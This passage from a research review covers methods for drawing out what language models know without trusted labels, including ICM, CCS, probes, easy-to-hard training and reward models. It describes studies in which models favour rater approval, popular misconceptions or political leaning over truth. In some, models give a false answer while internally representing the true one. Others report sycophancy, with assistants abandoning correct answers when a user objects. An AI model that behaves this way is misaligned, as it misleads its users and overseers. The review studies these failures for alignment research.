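| Author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

Five human annotators scored only 60% on the gender task, where guessing would give 50%. So ICM recovered a distinction that these people could not have taught by labeling examples. But the model may have learned it from human text during pretraining, since many authors state their gender in what they publish, and a model can link those statements to writing style.

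Mutual predictability seems to matter more than logical consistency. A label-free probe that Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed in 2022 relies on consistency alone and reached at most 63% on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues attribute such failures to other prominent features that also satisfy the consistency rules.

They also checked whether the models simply tolerate wrong labels. They randomly flipped enough true labels to match the accuracy of ICM's labels, then put each set in a prompt. ICM's labels worked substantially better. Its mistakes presumably follow the model's own version of the concept, which would make them less confusing than random ones. If so, ICM can't correct that version where it is wrong.

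In a larger test, the researchers trained two assistants from Claude 4 Sonnet, each using a different reward model. One reward model learned from 5,000 pairs of outputs that ICM had labeled according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The other learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained using ICM's labels scored better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

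The judge in this comparison was a reward model, so a high score could reflect either honesty or rater approval. The two reward models trained on Claude 4 Sonnet also differed more than the assistants did. With 5,000 examples, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average, and it reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the others were close to chance.

### A private taste in poems

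Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM had to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers filtered them so that only one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". That poem counted as the better one. The researchers told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

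The model could surely detect the word "sun", so it did not fail for lack of a representation. Nothing in the instruction connected the word with quality, and the search presumably settled on a more common idea of a good poem.

But the experiment is a weak test of salience, because no label-free method could have discovered the preference, whatever it relied on. A high score would have suggested that the labels had leaked. A more informative test would offer the model two salient concepts that both fit the task. Canavan and colleagues ran experiments closer to this, and all their methods lost accuracy when a distracting feature was highly salient.

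A few labels would probably be enough to solve the poem task. Suppose the preference could be for any of 1,000 features, and each wrong feature matches a label half the time. Ten labeled pairs would leave about one wrong candidate on average, and 15 would probably leave none.

### Random labels work surprisingly well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of ICM produced its results. They tried simpler methods on the same datasets and measured how far each one closed the performance gap between a model given no examples and a model prompted with many correctly labeled examples.

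One method put a few examples in the prompt and randomly labeled half of them true and half false. These labels carry no information about the right answers, yet the method closed 53–93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot responses ranked by people, a single randomly labeled example brought accuracy within one percentage point of prompting with true labels. On GSM8K, random labels reached at most about 61%, compared with about 68% for true labels.

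This fits the salience hypothesis well, since the examples can only indicate what kind of judgment the task requires. But part of the gap had little to do with concepts. The original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space improved accuracy a little when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labeled examples. Examples also show a base model what kind of answer to give, so closing the gap doesn't necessarily draw out that much hidden knowledge.

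Shrivastava and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples for the next. Bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap when they corrected contradictory predictions between rounds. Repeated fine-tuning on such labels closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuned models. Bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly, but it doesn't search for it. The intended concepts in these datasets may be so prominent that almost any reasonable method finds them.

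The close match with true labels also depended on small training sets. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly ten percentage points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases they gained nothing or fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger sets of true labels teach the model something new, which no elicitation method can do. They did not test ICM on training sets this large.

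They had trouble reproducing ICM even on small sets. When they ran the released code with settings the original team confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. Recognizing the peak in order to stop there would require true labels. But a member of the original team had independently replicated the findings with different code and a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence that label-free methods can do well on these datasets is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular algorithm.

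### An answer key inside the consistency rule

The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. Wen and colleagues say its consistency rule forbids two different answers from both being true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, however, the rule used the benchmark's true labels, requiring two answers to receive the same predicted label if their true labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

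One question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule required the algorithm to label all four true or all four false. A model that had learned only that Moscow is a capital could then label the other three correctly too. More generally, there are 32 ways to label five answers to a question, but this rule leaves only two. The true labels therefore supply four of the five bits of information, and the model needs to supply only one.

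Removing the consistency rule made ICM only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, so the leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, though it may explain some of ICM's nine-point lead over GPT-4o's labels. The leak matters because TruthfulQA is the one benchmark here that sets truth against popular belief. Without the leak, ICM's score of 90.9% would be good evidence that truth was more prominent than popular belief.

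### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory of why such methods can work. They treat a set of answers as coherent if a pretrained model can describe it in few bits. As in the description-length measure for probes, an answer with probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, and the model predicts each answer from the ones before it. Coherence is the negative of the total cost:

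*χ* = log₂ *P*(answer 1) + log₂ *P*(answer 2 given answer 1) + …

If the order of the answers doesn't matter, this is the logarithm of their joint probability.

In their example, someone has mayonnaise with both burgers and fries with probability 0.3. Otherwise, they have mustard or another sauce on the burger and ketchup or another sauce with the fries, and each of these four combinations has probability 0.175. Guessing the most likely sauce for each food separately would rule out mayonnaise, which has probability 0.3 compared with 0.35 for each alternative. But mayonnaise with both is the most probable combination, with a surprisal of 1.74 bits compared with 2.51 for each of the others, so looking for coherence across the choices can reveal a pattern that separate guesses miss.

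ICM predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones. In the example, answering mayonnaise for one food makes the same answer certain for the other, so ICM would give the pair a perfect predictability score even if its joint probability were only 1%. Coherence would penalize the pair by 6.6 bits. This difference may help explain why ICM needs consistency rules to avoid labeling everything true.

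When some true labels are available, Qiu and colleagues propose choosing answers that fit them and have a short description. They prove a limit on the gap between accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the labeled ones. With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the limit is about 11 percentage points for answers that take 10 bits to describe and 32 points for answers that take 100 bits. They also show that the best worst-case guarantee of this kind comes from the prior closest to the true source of the answers, and argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available.

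These guarantees require labels. For coherence alone, the researchers offer a conjecture and a heuristic argument. They say they have not compared coherence with other ways of penalizing complicated answers.

The larger difficulty is that a pretrained model approximates what people write, including their mistakes, so what it finds probable may be false. Qiu and colleagues reply that most coherent falsehoods contradict the pretraining data and are therefore improbable under the model. This is reasonable for an obscure conspiracy theory, but less so for a misconception that appears often in the data.

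Coherence could still favor the truth if mistakes vary more than correct answers do. Suppose a model starts with odds of four to one, or two bits, that the answers come from the general public and not from experts. If each expert answer has a probability of 0.95 and each popular answer only 0.6, because people make different mistakes, the expert answers gain 0.66 bits per question and overtake the popular ones on the fourth question. If popular answers are just as predictable as expert ones, they stay two bits ahead however many questions the model considers.

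Coherence also applies to things other than truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to infer the values of particular personas, on the grounds that a person's position on one issue constrains their positions on related ones. A rater's opinions might be just as coherent. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) defines coherence differently, as consistent outputs for equivalent inputs, but a model that repeated a misconception for every phrasing of a question would also meet that definition.

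Qiu and colleagues' experiments give some reason for optimism. A very small model judged GPT-5's solutions to difficult math problems, some of which were deliberately wrong but written to be convincing. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it considered each solution individually, but a score based on how well solutions to related problems predicted one another favored the honest ones. It is unclear whether this would work for mistakes that GPT-5 had not been asked to make.

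Another experiment compared base and chat models as priors. In larger models, coherence under base models matched answer quality better than coherence under chat models did. But the measure of quality was each answering model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the response they prefer, so the result may reflect rater approval as much as truth.

### Labels for easy questions only

Developers can often label easy questions even when they can't label hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard examples, and with no examples. They then calculated how much of the improvement from training on hard examples could be achieved by training on easy ones. This measure is like PGR, but its baseline is the strong model's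 own accuracy without training instead of a weaker supervisor's accuracy.

With Llama 2 70B, easy examples usually recovered 70–100% of the gap on science, math and general-knowledge questions, and eight or ten examples in a prompt were enough. On college-level science and math, third-grade science questions recovered 57% of the gap, compared with 74% for eighth-grade questions. Easy labels could also work better than hard ones when the hard ones were less reliable, as in one test on hard questions where 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

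Ten easy questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples elicit knowledge the model already has. They suggested that training might lead the model to rely on a representation of truthfulness that is the same at every level of difficulty, but they did not test for one. They also could not rule out that the models had memorized benchmark answers during pretraining. They found that trivial questions in the right format were less effective examples, so the models were learning more than the format. This result also counts somewhat against their suggestion, since trivial examples should work just as well if difficulty makes no difference.

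Later results were less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to sort the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. They then fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. Gains were mostly limited to nearby levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Some models became less accurate than they were before fine-tuning.

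The two studies define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures such as school grade often had little to do with how difficult questions were for models, so a set of questions that people find hard may include many that are easy for a model. Their hardest level consists of questions that most models get wrong. A model may get these wrong because it lacks the knowledge, even if it has selected the right concept. Human difficulty is the more relevant measure for developers who can't label hard questions themselves.

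Kordi and colleagues also started with instruction-trained models, which may have left less knowledge to elicit, and they used only ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems helped with harder ones under every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The benefit almost disappeared, or became negative, when the test presented the same procedures in a different representation. This is further evidence that easy-to-hard generalization depends on more than the concept a model has selected.

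Easy questions with reliable labels are a real case of the training set with no disputed examples, where the model's initial preference determines whether it learns truth or rater approval. These benchmarks cannot distinguish the two outcomes, because people also supplied the answers to the hard questions. A model that predicts what an expert would say can score as well as one that reports what is true. The two models would differ on questions that experts get wrong or cannot yet answer. These include unsolved scientific questions, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to those.

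## What happens when another concept is more salient than the intended one?

A method that uses no labels needs another way to distinguish truth from everything else a model represents, including what experts or ordinary people would say. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe to give answers consistent with this rule.

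### Looking for truth by its logic

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activations for both. The two texts differ in their answer word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, a probe could satisfy the rule just by detecting the answer word.

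The probe gives the "Yes" text a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability *p*⁻. Training minimizes the average, over all pairs, of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalizes a lack of confidence and is small only when one of the probabilities is near zero. For the question "Do people use only a tenth of their brains?", four probes might score as follows.

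| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Burns and colleagues expected few other features to pass this test. A probe for a feature such as topic or formality would give both texts in a pair nearly the same probability and so have a high loss. But a probe for the correct answer and a probe for the misconception have exactly the same loss here. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers reported whichever reading was more accurate.

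Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%.

Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a salient feature. CCS sometimes did well with a single pair of texts, and a simpler method reached 70.1% accuracy. This method subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair and finds the direction along which the differences vary most (the top principal component). It doesn't use the consistency rule, so its success suggests that CCS worked mainly because truth was salient in these datasets, and much less because truth is logically consistent.

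### Banana, shed and Alice's opinion

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the consistency rule does not favor truth over other ways of answering. For any pattern of yes-or-no answers, a probe that gives 1 to the chosen text in each pair and 0 to the other has zero loss, because its probabilities add up to one and it is fully confident. One such pattern is "what most people believe". They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be altered to give any other pattern of answers without changing its loss.

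The theorems do not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues argued that the outcome depends on which feature the model, the prompt and the training algorithm make most prominent. This is close to the salience hypothesis, except that the most prominent feature need not be truth.

To test this, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%) for CCS and for two methods that ignore consistency. Those two methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting points.

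A probe's ability to find this feature is odd because both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so anything the word simply adds to the activations should cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The activations must have also encoded some combination of the added word and the label, such as "banana with positive or shed with negative". A model can apparently represent even a useless combination so prominently that these methods miss the intended concept.

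In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced an expert named Alice, whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The label-free methods then picked up Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that the probes might only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. The prompt also made agreement with Alice the most likely continuation, so a probe that tracked likelihood would have given the same results. In a smaller model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

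In another experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic. The examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The experiment never stated her opinion on the new texts, but when these were about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given. Those probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points. The other label-free methods mostly remained accurate.

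Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the intended concept was still represented. If models contained only a few truth-like features, researchers could list them and check them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because predicting text from the internet should reward a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. These beliefs could be as consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic might not exclude them.

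### A professor's answer to a math problem

Canavan and colleagues tested more methods and more natural distractions. They used the base model Llama 3.1 8B for the tests of competing features. The main methods they compared are listed below.

| Method | How it judges a claim | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Compares the model's probabilities for answers such as "True" and "False" | None |
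| Random examples | Adds examples with random labels to the prompt | None |
| Bootstrapped prompt | Adds examples that the model labeled in earlier rounds | None |
| CCS | Reads a direction that satisfies the consistency rule | None |
| Principal component | Reads the direction of greatest variation between paired texts | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Reads a direction learned from statements about which number is larger | Easy task only |

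The researchers first used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to judge which was more correct. They then added a distracting feature to one solution, chosen at random so that the feature carried no information about which was correct. They wrote that a professor had given the same answer, added extra punctuation, or changed the tense.

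Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the professor's agreement was added. With extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and with a changed tense, most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggested that the professor's opinion was the most salient of the three features and therefore the most likely to displace the truth.

However, a professor's answer is usually good evidence about a math problem. Suppose a model is 70% confident in the first of two solutions, but a professor who is right nine times out of ten prefers the second. By Bayes's rule, the model's confidence in the first should fall to about 21%. A model whose only goal was accuracy could therefore change its answer, since it isn't told that the professor's opinion is random. Some of the lost accuracy might come from reasonable deference, which is hard to distinguish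 here from a preference for approval.

### Political leaning instead of accuracy

This objection applies less easily to the next test, which used LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components.

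An eight-billion-parameter model probably doesn't encode whether many of these statements are true, but that alone would not produce this result. A method that tracked correctness badly would match the correctness labels slightly more often than chance and the political labels no more often than chance. These methods must have been tracking political leaning, or something closely related to it.

The pattern was similar for Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers generally matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels, except with bootstrapped prompting. The label-free methods had only the wording of the question to identify the intended concept, and this was often not enough.

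A larger model had the same problem in a related test. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a mixture of math solutions and political opinions. A good method would have been confident about the math and uncertain about the opinions, but CCS separated math from politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2026 blog post about the same experiments, reports that bootstrapped prompting came to classify all the liberal answers as correct. Repeatedly feeding a model its own labels can evidently strengthen whichever concept was most salient at the start.

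### Combining predictors and adding easy labels

If the most prominent concept is the wrong one, a less prominent direction may still represent the truth. One remedy is to remove the more prominent concept first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, but the next most salient feature need not be knowledge. Its method sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts averages within each cluster, which should reduce the influence of features that separate the clusters. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems that included a professor's opinion, it did not noticeably improve accuracy.

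They also tried ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. One way to build an ensemble is by consensus. Each new probe labels the training examples, and if it disagrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of them, the method reverses the probe's scores. This stops the probes from canceling each other out. But most of the probes could still follow a competing concept, and consensus would then strengthen that concept.

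Another way is to give more weight to probes with a higher AUROC on the easy labels. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In Canavan and colleagues' weighting formula, a probe that scores 0.9 on the easy task counts about 55 times as much as one that scores 0.5. They also trained a single probe by combining the CCS loss on the hard questions with ordinary supervised training on the easy labels.

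These methods helped in some cases, but none did well across all the tests. Ensembles of principal components favored factual correctness over political leaning on LIAR but failed to favor sexual explicitness over toxicity on Civil Comments. In one test with a professor's opinion, rescaling the probes to have equal influence made the ensembles worse, so some of the directions with the greatest variation must have been useful.

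Easy labels were more helpful in a separate test on computer commands, some of which installed malware. The training set contained few or no malware commands. The easy-to-hard probe, which had learned only from comparisons of numbers, still reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8B model, it reached only 0.67. The larger model's better result is encouraging, but the test covered only one task and two models.

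Easy labels also can't exclude a concept unless it gives wrong answers on the easy task. Political leaning doesn't help determine whether one number is larger than another, so a probe for it should receive little weight. But almost everyone answers such questions correctly, so a probe for what people believe could receive as much weight as a probe for truth. The same could happen with any training set that has no disputed cases.

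### Does this refute the hypothesis?

These results count against the claim that truth is generally the most salient concept in a base model. They fit better with the claim that a model tends to follow whichever concept is most salient. But the second claim explains benign generalization only where the intended concept is the most salient one, and it predicts bad generalization everywhere else.

Even this weaker claim has limited support. The researchers concluded that political leaning was more salient than factual correctness partly because most methods followed it, which is the failure that salience is supposed to explain. Comparing the two concepts' description lengths in advance would be a stronger test.

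Some of the methods also favor prominent features by design. The top principal component is the direction of greatest variation, so it will find whichever concept varies most, and its failure on LIAR is weak evidence about training in general. The failures of prompting and the easy-to-hard probe are more informative because neither method searches for variation. The easy-to-hard probe was trained without any political statements, yet its direction still agreed better with political leaning than with factual correctness.

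The effect of labels for the task itself is less clear. Political leaning matches the correctness labels on LIAR only about half the time, so even mediocre labels would count against it. In the earlier Bayesian example, labels that were 80% accurate gave truth an average gain of 0.193 nats per label over a rule of this kind. If political leaning started 10 nats ahead (odds of about 22,000 to 1), 52 such labels would cancel its lead, but they would not rule out rater approval.

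Canavan and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so their results are direct evidence about prompts and probes but only indirect evidence about ordinary training on weak labels.

### Reward models that prefer familiar text

An older set of experiments does include fine-tuning on labels. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from LLaMA base models with up to 30 billion parameters to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better. They then tested the reward models on different kinds of instruction, using 69 combinations of training and test data.

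Many of the results looked like benign generalization. After training on Python programming problems, the largest model was 84% accurate on questions about American history. Training on easy visual puzzles (converted to text) gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. These results seem to show that the labels pointed the model to a general concept of following instructions.

In other tests, the intended concept and a competing one favored different responses. For example, an instruction might ask for the name of an animal that barks, forbid capital letters and mention a $100 reward for using them. A model trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. It also favored common misconceptions and typical human reasoning errors. When the instruction explicitly asked for a wrong answer, the model tended to prefer the right one. Accuracy was the competing concept in that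 test, so even a salient concept of truth could lead a model away from what its developers wanted.

Clymer and colleagues describe the models as favoring "personas" that resemble internet text, such as a helpful person who would like to earn $100. The reward model chose the response to which the base model assigns a higher probability on 70% of test examples, but it agreed with the correct labels on only 66%. This is surprising because nothing built into a reward model favors probable text. Its final layer starts with random weights, and reversing the training labels would reverse its preferences.

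The researchers considered three explanations. One was that the model couldn't recognize the right response when it was improbable. But after training on labels from the test tasks, the model did almost perfectly on most of them. Such training can teach new skills, so this result may overstate what the model could do beforehand. Even so, its ability on a task hardly correlated with how well it had generalized to that task.

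Another explanation was that the model had learned to use probability as a cue because the better responses in its training data were usually the more probable ones. If so, models should have relied on probability more after training on data where it was a better guide, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggested that features common in pretraining data, such as an agreeable persona, are more salient to the model. They considered their evidence for this weak and did not measure the salience of any persona before training.

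Larger models did better on tests that changed only the subject, difficulty or format. They showed no average improvement on tests designed to expose the wrong concept, and across all the tests their mistakes coincided more often with a preference for probable text. The largest model was only about ten times the size of the smallest, so it is unclear whether these trends would continue. But the results do not suggest that the intended concept automatically becomes the most salient one as models grow.

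Some methods that read a direction from the model's activations did slightly better than fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues compared the methods on 15 of the hardest combinations. They scored each method by its gain in accuracy over always choosing the more probable response, divided by the accuracy the model could reach. The best possible score was about 48%. Fine-tuning and CCS each scored 4%, and a method that uses the difference between the average activations for good and bad responses scored 12%. Even that method was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 combinations.

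### Larger models and labels that separate the concepts

More recent work tests larger models, though mostly with supervised probes for truth or lying instead of label-free methods. Von Klinski and colleagues studied three assistant models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had the models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe passed if it scored the true answers higher than the false ones.

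Most of the older probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but they could have achieved this by recognizing the instruction. Every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and every true answer followed an ordinary instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the character's instruction, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The AUROC of another probe, which uses the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Both probes then tended to rate the false answer as more truthful.

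Political characters can have similar effects. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared probe readings for controversial statements while eight models played liberal or conservative characters. All but one of the significant differences were in the expected direction. However, many controversial statements have no agreed truth value, so this is weaker evidence that a probe has stopped tracking truth.

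Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding cases where an instruction required a false answer. The model assigned these false answers a probability above 99%, so a probe that tracked obedience or likelihood would get them wrong. The new probe scored 0.98 on the characters' answers in both versions of the test, although it had seen no such characters in training. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore already distinguished true from false answers in a way a probe could read. The older probes had missed this distinction because their training labels also fit other concepts.

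Sturgeon and colleagues found another sign that competing concepts can be separated. The direction that distinguished what people of a historical period believed from what they rejected was almost at right angles to the direction for truth. A few well-chosen labels could therefore, in principle, train a probe to use one direction and not the other.

It is hard to know which cases to choose. Von Klinski and colleagues could add disputed cases because they had already identified obedience and likelihood as competitors and knew the correct answers. They also found that removing known competitors may not be enough. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on separate tests for likelihood, obedience and a character's stated belief, yet it scored only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character's instruction. The probe was probably tracking something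 else, still unidentified, instead of truth.

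## Do models also represent what a rater would approve, and which concept does human feedback teach?

Burns and colleagues warned that a model pretrained on human text could copy a human supervisor much more easily than their large models copied small ones. They called this difference "imitation saliency" and wrote that it "may inflate generalization performance today". They suggested having third-graders supervise the strongest available models to see whether the results would resemble those from small-model supervisors.

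The reward-modeling experiment in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is one reason to doubt that human approval is always easy to learn. People's preferences were the intended concept there, and student models still recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. A base model may represent whether most people believe a claim about brains and still predict poorly which of two chatbot replies a paid rater will choose. How strongly rater approval competes with the intended concept depends on what models represent about other people's judgments.

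### What a character in a story believes

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, on false-belief stories. Psychologists use these stories to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." For each attention head, a component that moves information between words, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

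Probes for truth were accurate on many attention heads. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a small group in the middle layers. However, the coworker always makes the swap in this story, so a truth probe could succeed just by checking whether the statement names the milk mentioned last.

That shortcut doesn't work for Noor's belief. She thinks the pitcher contains almond milk if she saw the swap and oat milk if she didn't. No weighted sum of "Noor saw the swap" and "the statement says almond" gives the right answer in all four cases, so the successful heads must already combine the two.

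To test whether Mistral uses this information, Zhu and colleagues pushed its activations towards "the character believes this, but it is false". Its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on stories with a well-informed character fell from 95% to 85%. Pushing in random directions had almost no effect. In DeepSeek-7B, a second chat model, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories where it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. The push may mostly have made DeepSeek favor answers that suit an uninformed character, regardless of what the character knew.

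Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the mechanism that separates belief from reality, mainly in base models. Their prompts contained sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied a small part of the model's activations from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed. One part stored the color, and it worked almost equally well for questions about Anna's belief and questions about the real cup. A separate part, at the last word of the question, determined whether the model answered with the believed color or the real one. Copying that part from a prompt about a different object switched the answer between the two colors in every case and never carried over the other prompt's color.

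The belief and reality switches were directions nearly at right angles to each other. Removing the belief switch from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had little effect.

If a model handles raters' views in this way, it may compute both a true answer and an approved answer when needed and select one, rather than keep them as two features of different strength, as in the linear example with truth and approval. Feedback could then change the model's answers by changing the selection, which might take very little training. Steele and colleagues did not study feedback, so this is only a possibility.

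When the question mentioned neither Anna nor reality and began "The cup is", the models gave the real color 75–100% of the time, a default that favors the salience hypothesis. But the text had specified which color was real, information that a rater's labels don't provide.

Their work also illustrates a limit of probes, which can find a distinction that the model doesn't use to choose its answer. In one instruction-trained model, a linear probe on the activations for the color words alone could tell with perfect accuracy whether a color belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But the part of those activations that controlled the answer did not encode this distinction.

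The model can read in a story what Noor saw or what Anna believes, but it isn't given a rater's beliefs. The historical figures in Sturgeon and colleagues' study are closer to raters in this respect, because the model had to supply their beliefs from what it had already learned.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

A model could also represent the truth while giving the answer that someone else would give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately built models that do this. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a flawed rule if it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never".

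The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually tracked the correct answer even while the model's output followed Bob's rule. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

The models also seem to have represented Bob's answers on Alice's prompts. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers on his own prompts did not switch to the correct answers on Alice's prompts, even though the models' output did. The models apparently represented both the truth and the competing rule, regardless of which one they were following.

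In later layers, probes sometimes tracked the model's output instead of the truth. Someone who fitted a probe there could conclude that the model no longer represented the truth, even though a probe a few layers earlier would have found it. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as in the best layer, measured only on the kind of prompt the probe was trained on.

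The probes may detect something narrower than truth. Alice is always right, so "what is true" and "what Alice would say" fit the labels equally well, and several of the prompts ask what Alice or Bob thinks. Some of Bob's rules also depend on the truth. In the addition task, he accepts a sum if it equals the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so the model has to work out the correct sum to answer as he would. But this dependence can't explain all the results. When the question is whether a city lies in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob answers according to whether it lies in the east, which doesn't require knowing whether it is in the north. The best method still recovered 92% of the gap on that task.

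A larger difference from ordinary feedback is that quirky models receive correct answers throughout training, along with a name that marks when to ignore them. A company's rater provides no such marker, and training may not keep reinforcing a separate representation of the correct answer. The experiment shows that a model can retain the correct answer while giving a different one, but it doesn't measure how often feedback training has this result.

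It also adds to the doubts about methods that don't use labels. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy prompts, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts, including Bob's. The principal-component method recovered 54% and 36% in the same two cases.

### Can a probe detect sycophancy?

Researchers have looked for a more direct sign of approval in sycophancy, where an assistant pleases its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small assistant models questions from TruthfulQA and followed each answer with a user objection such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B 51.7%.

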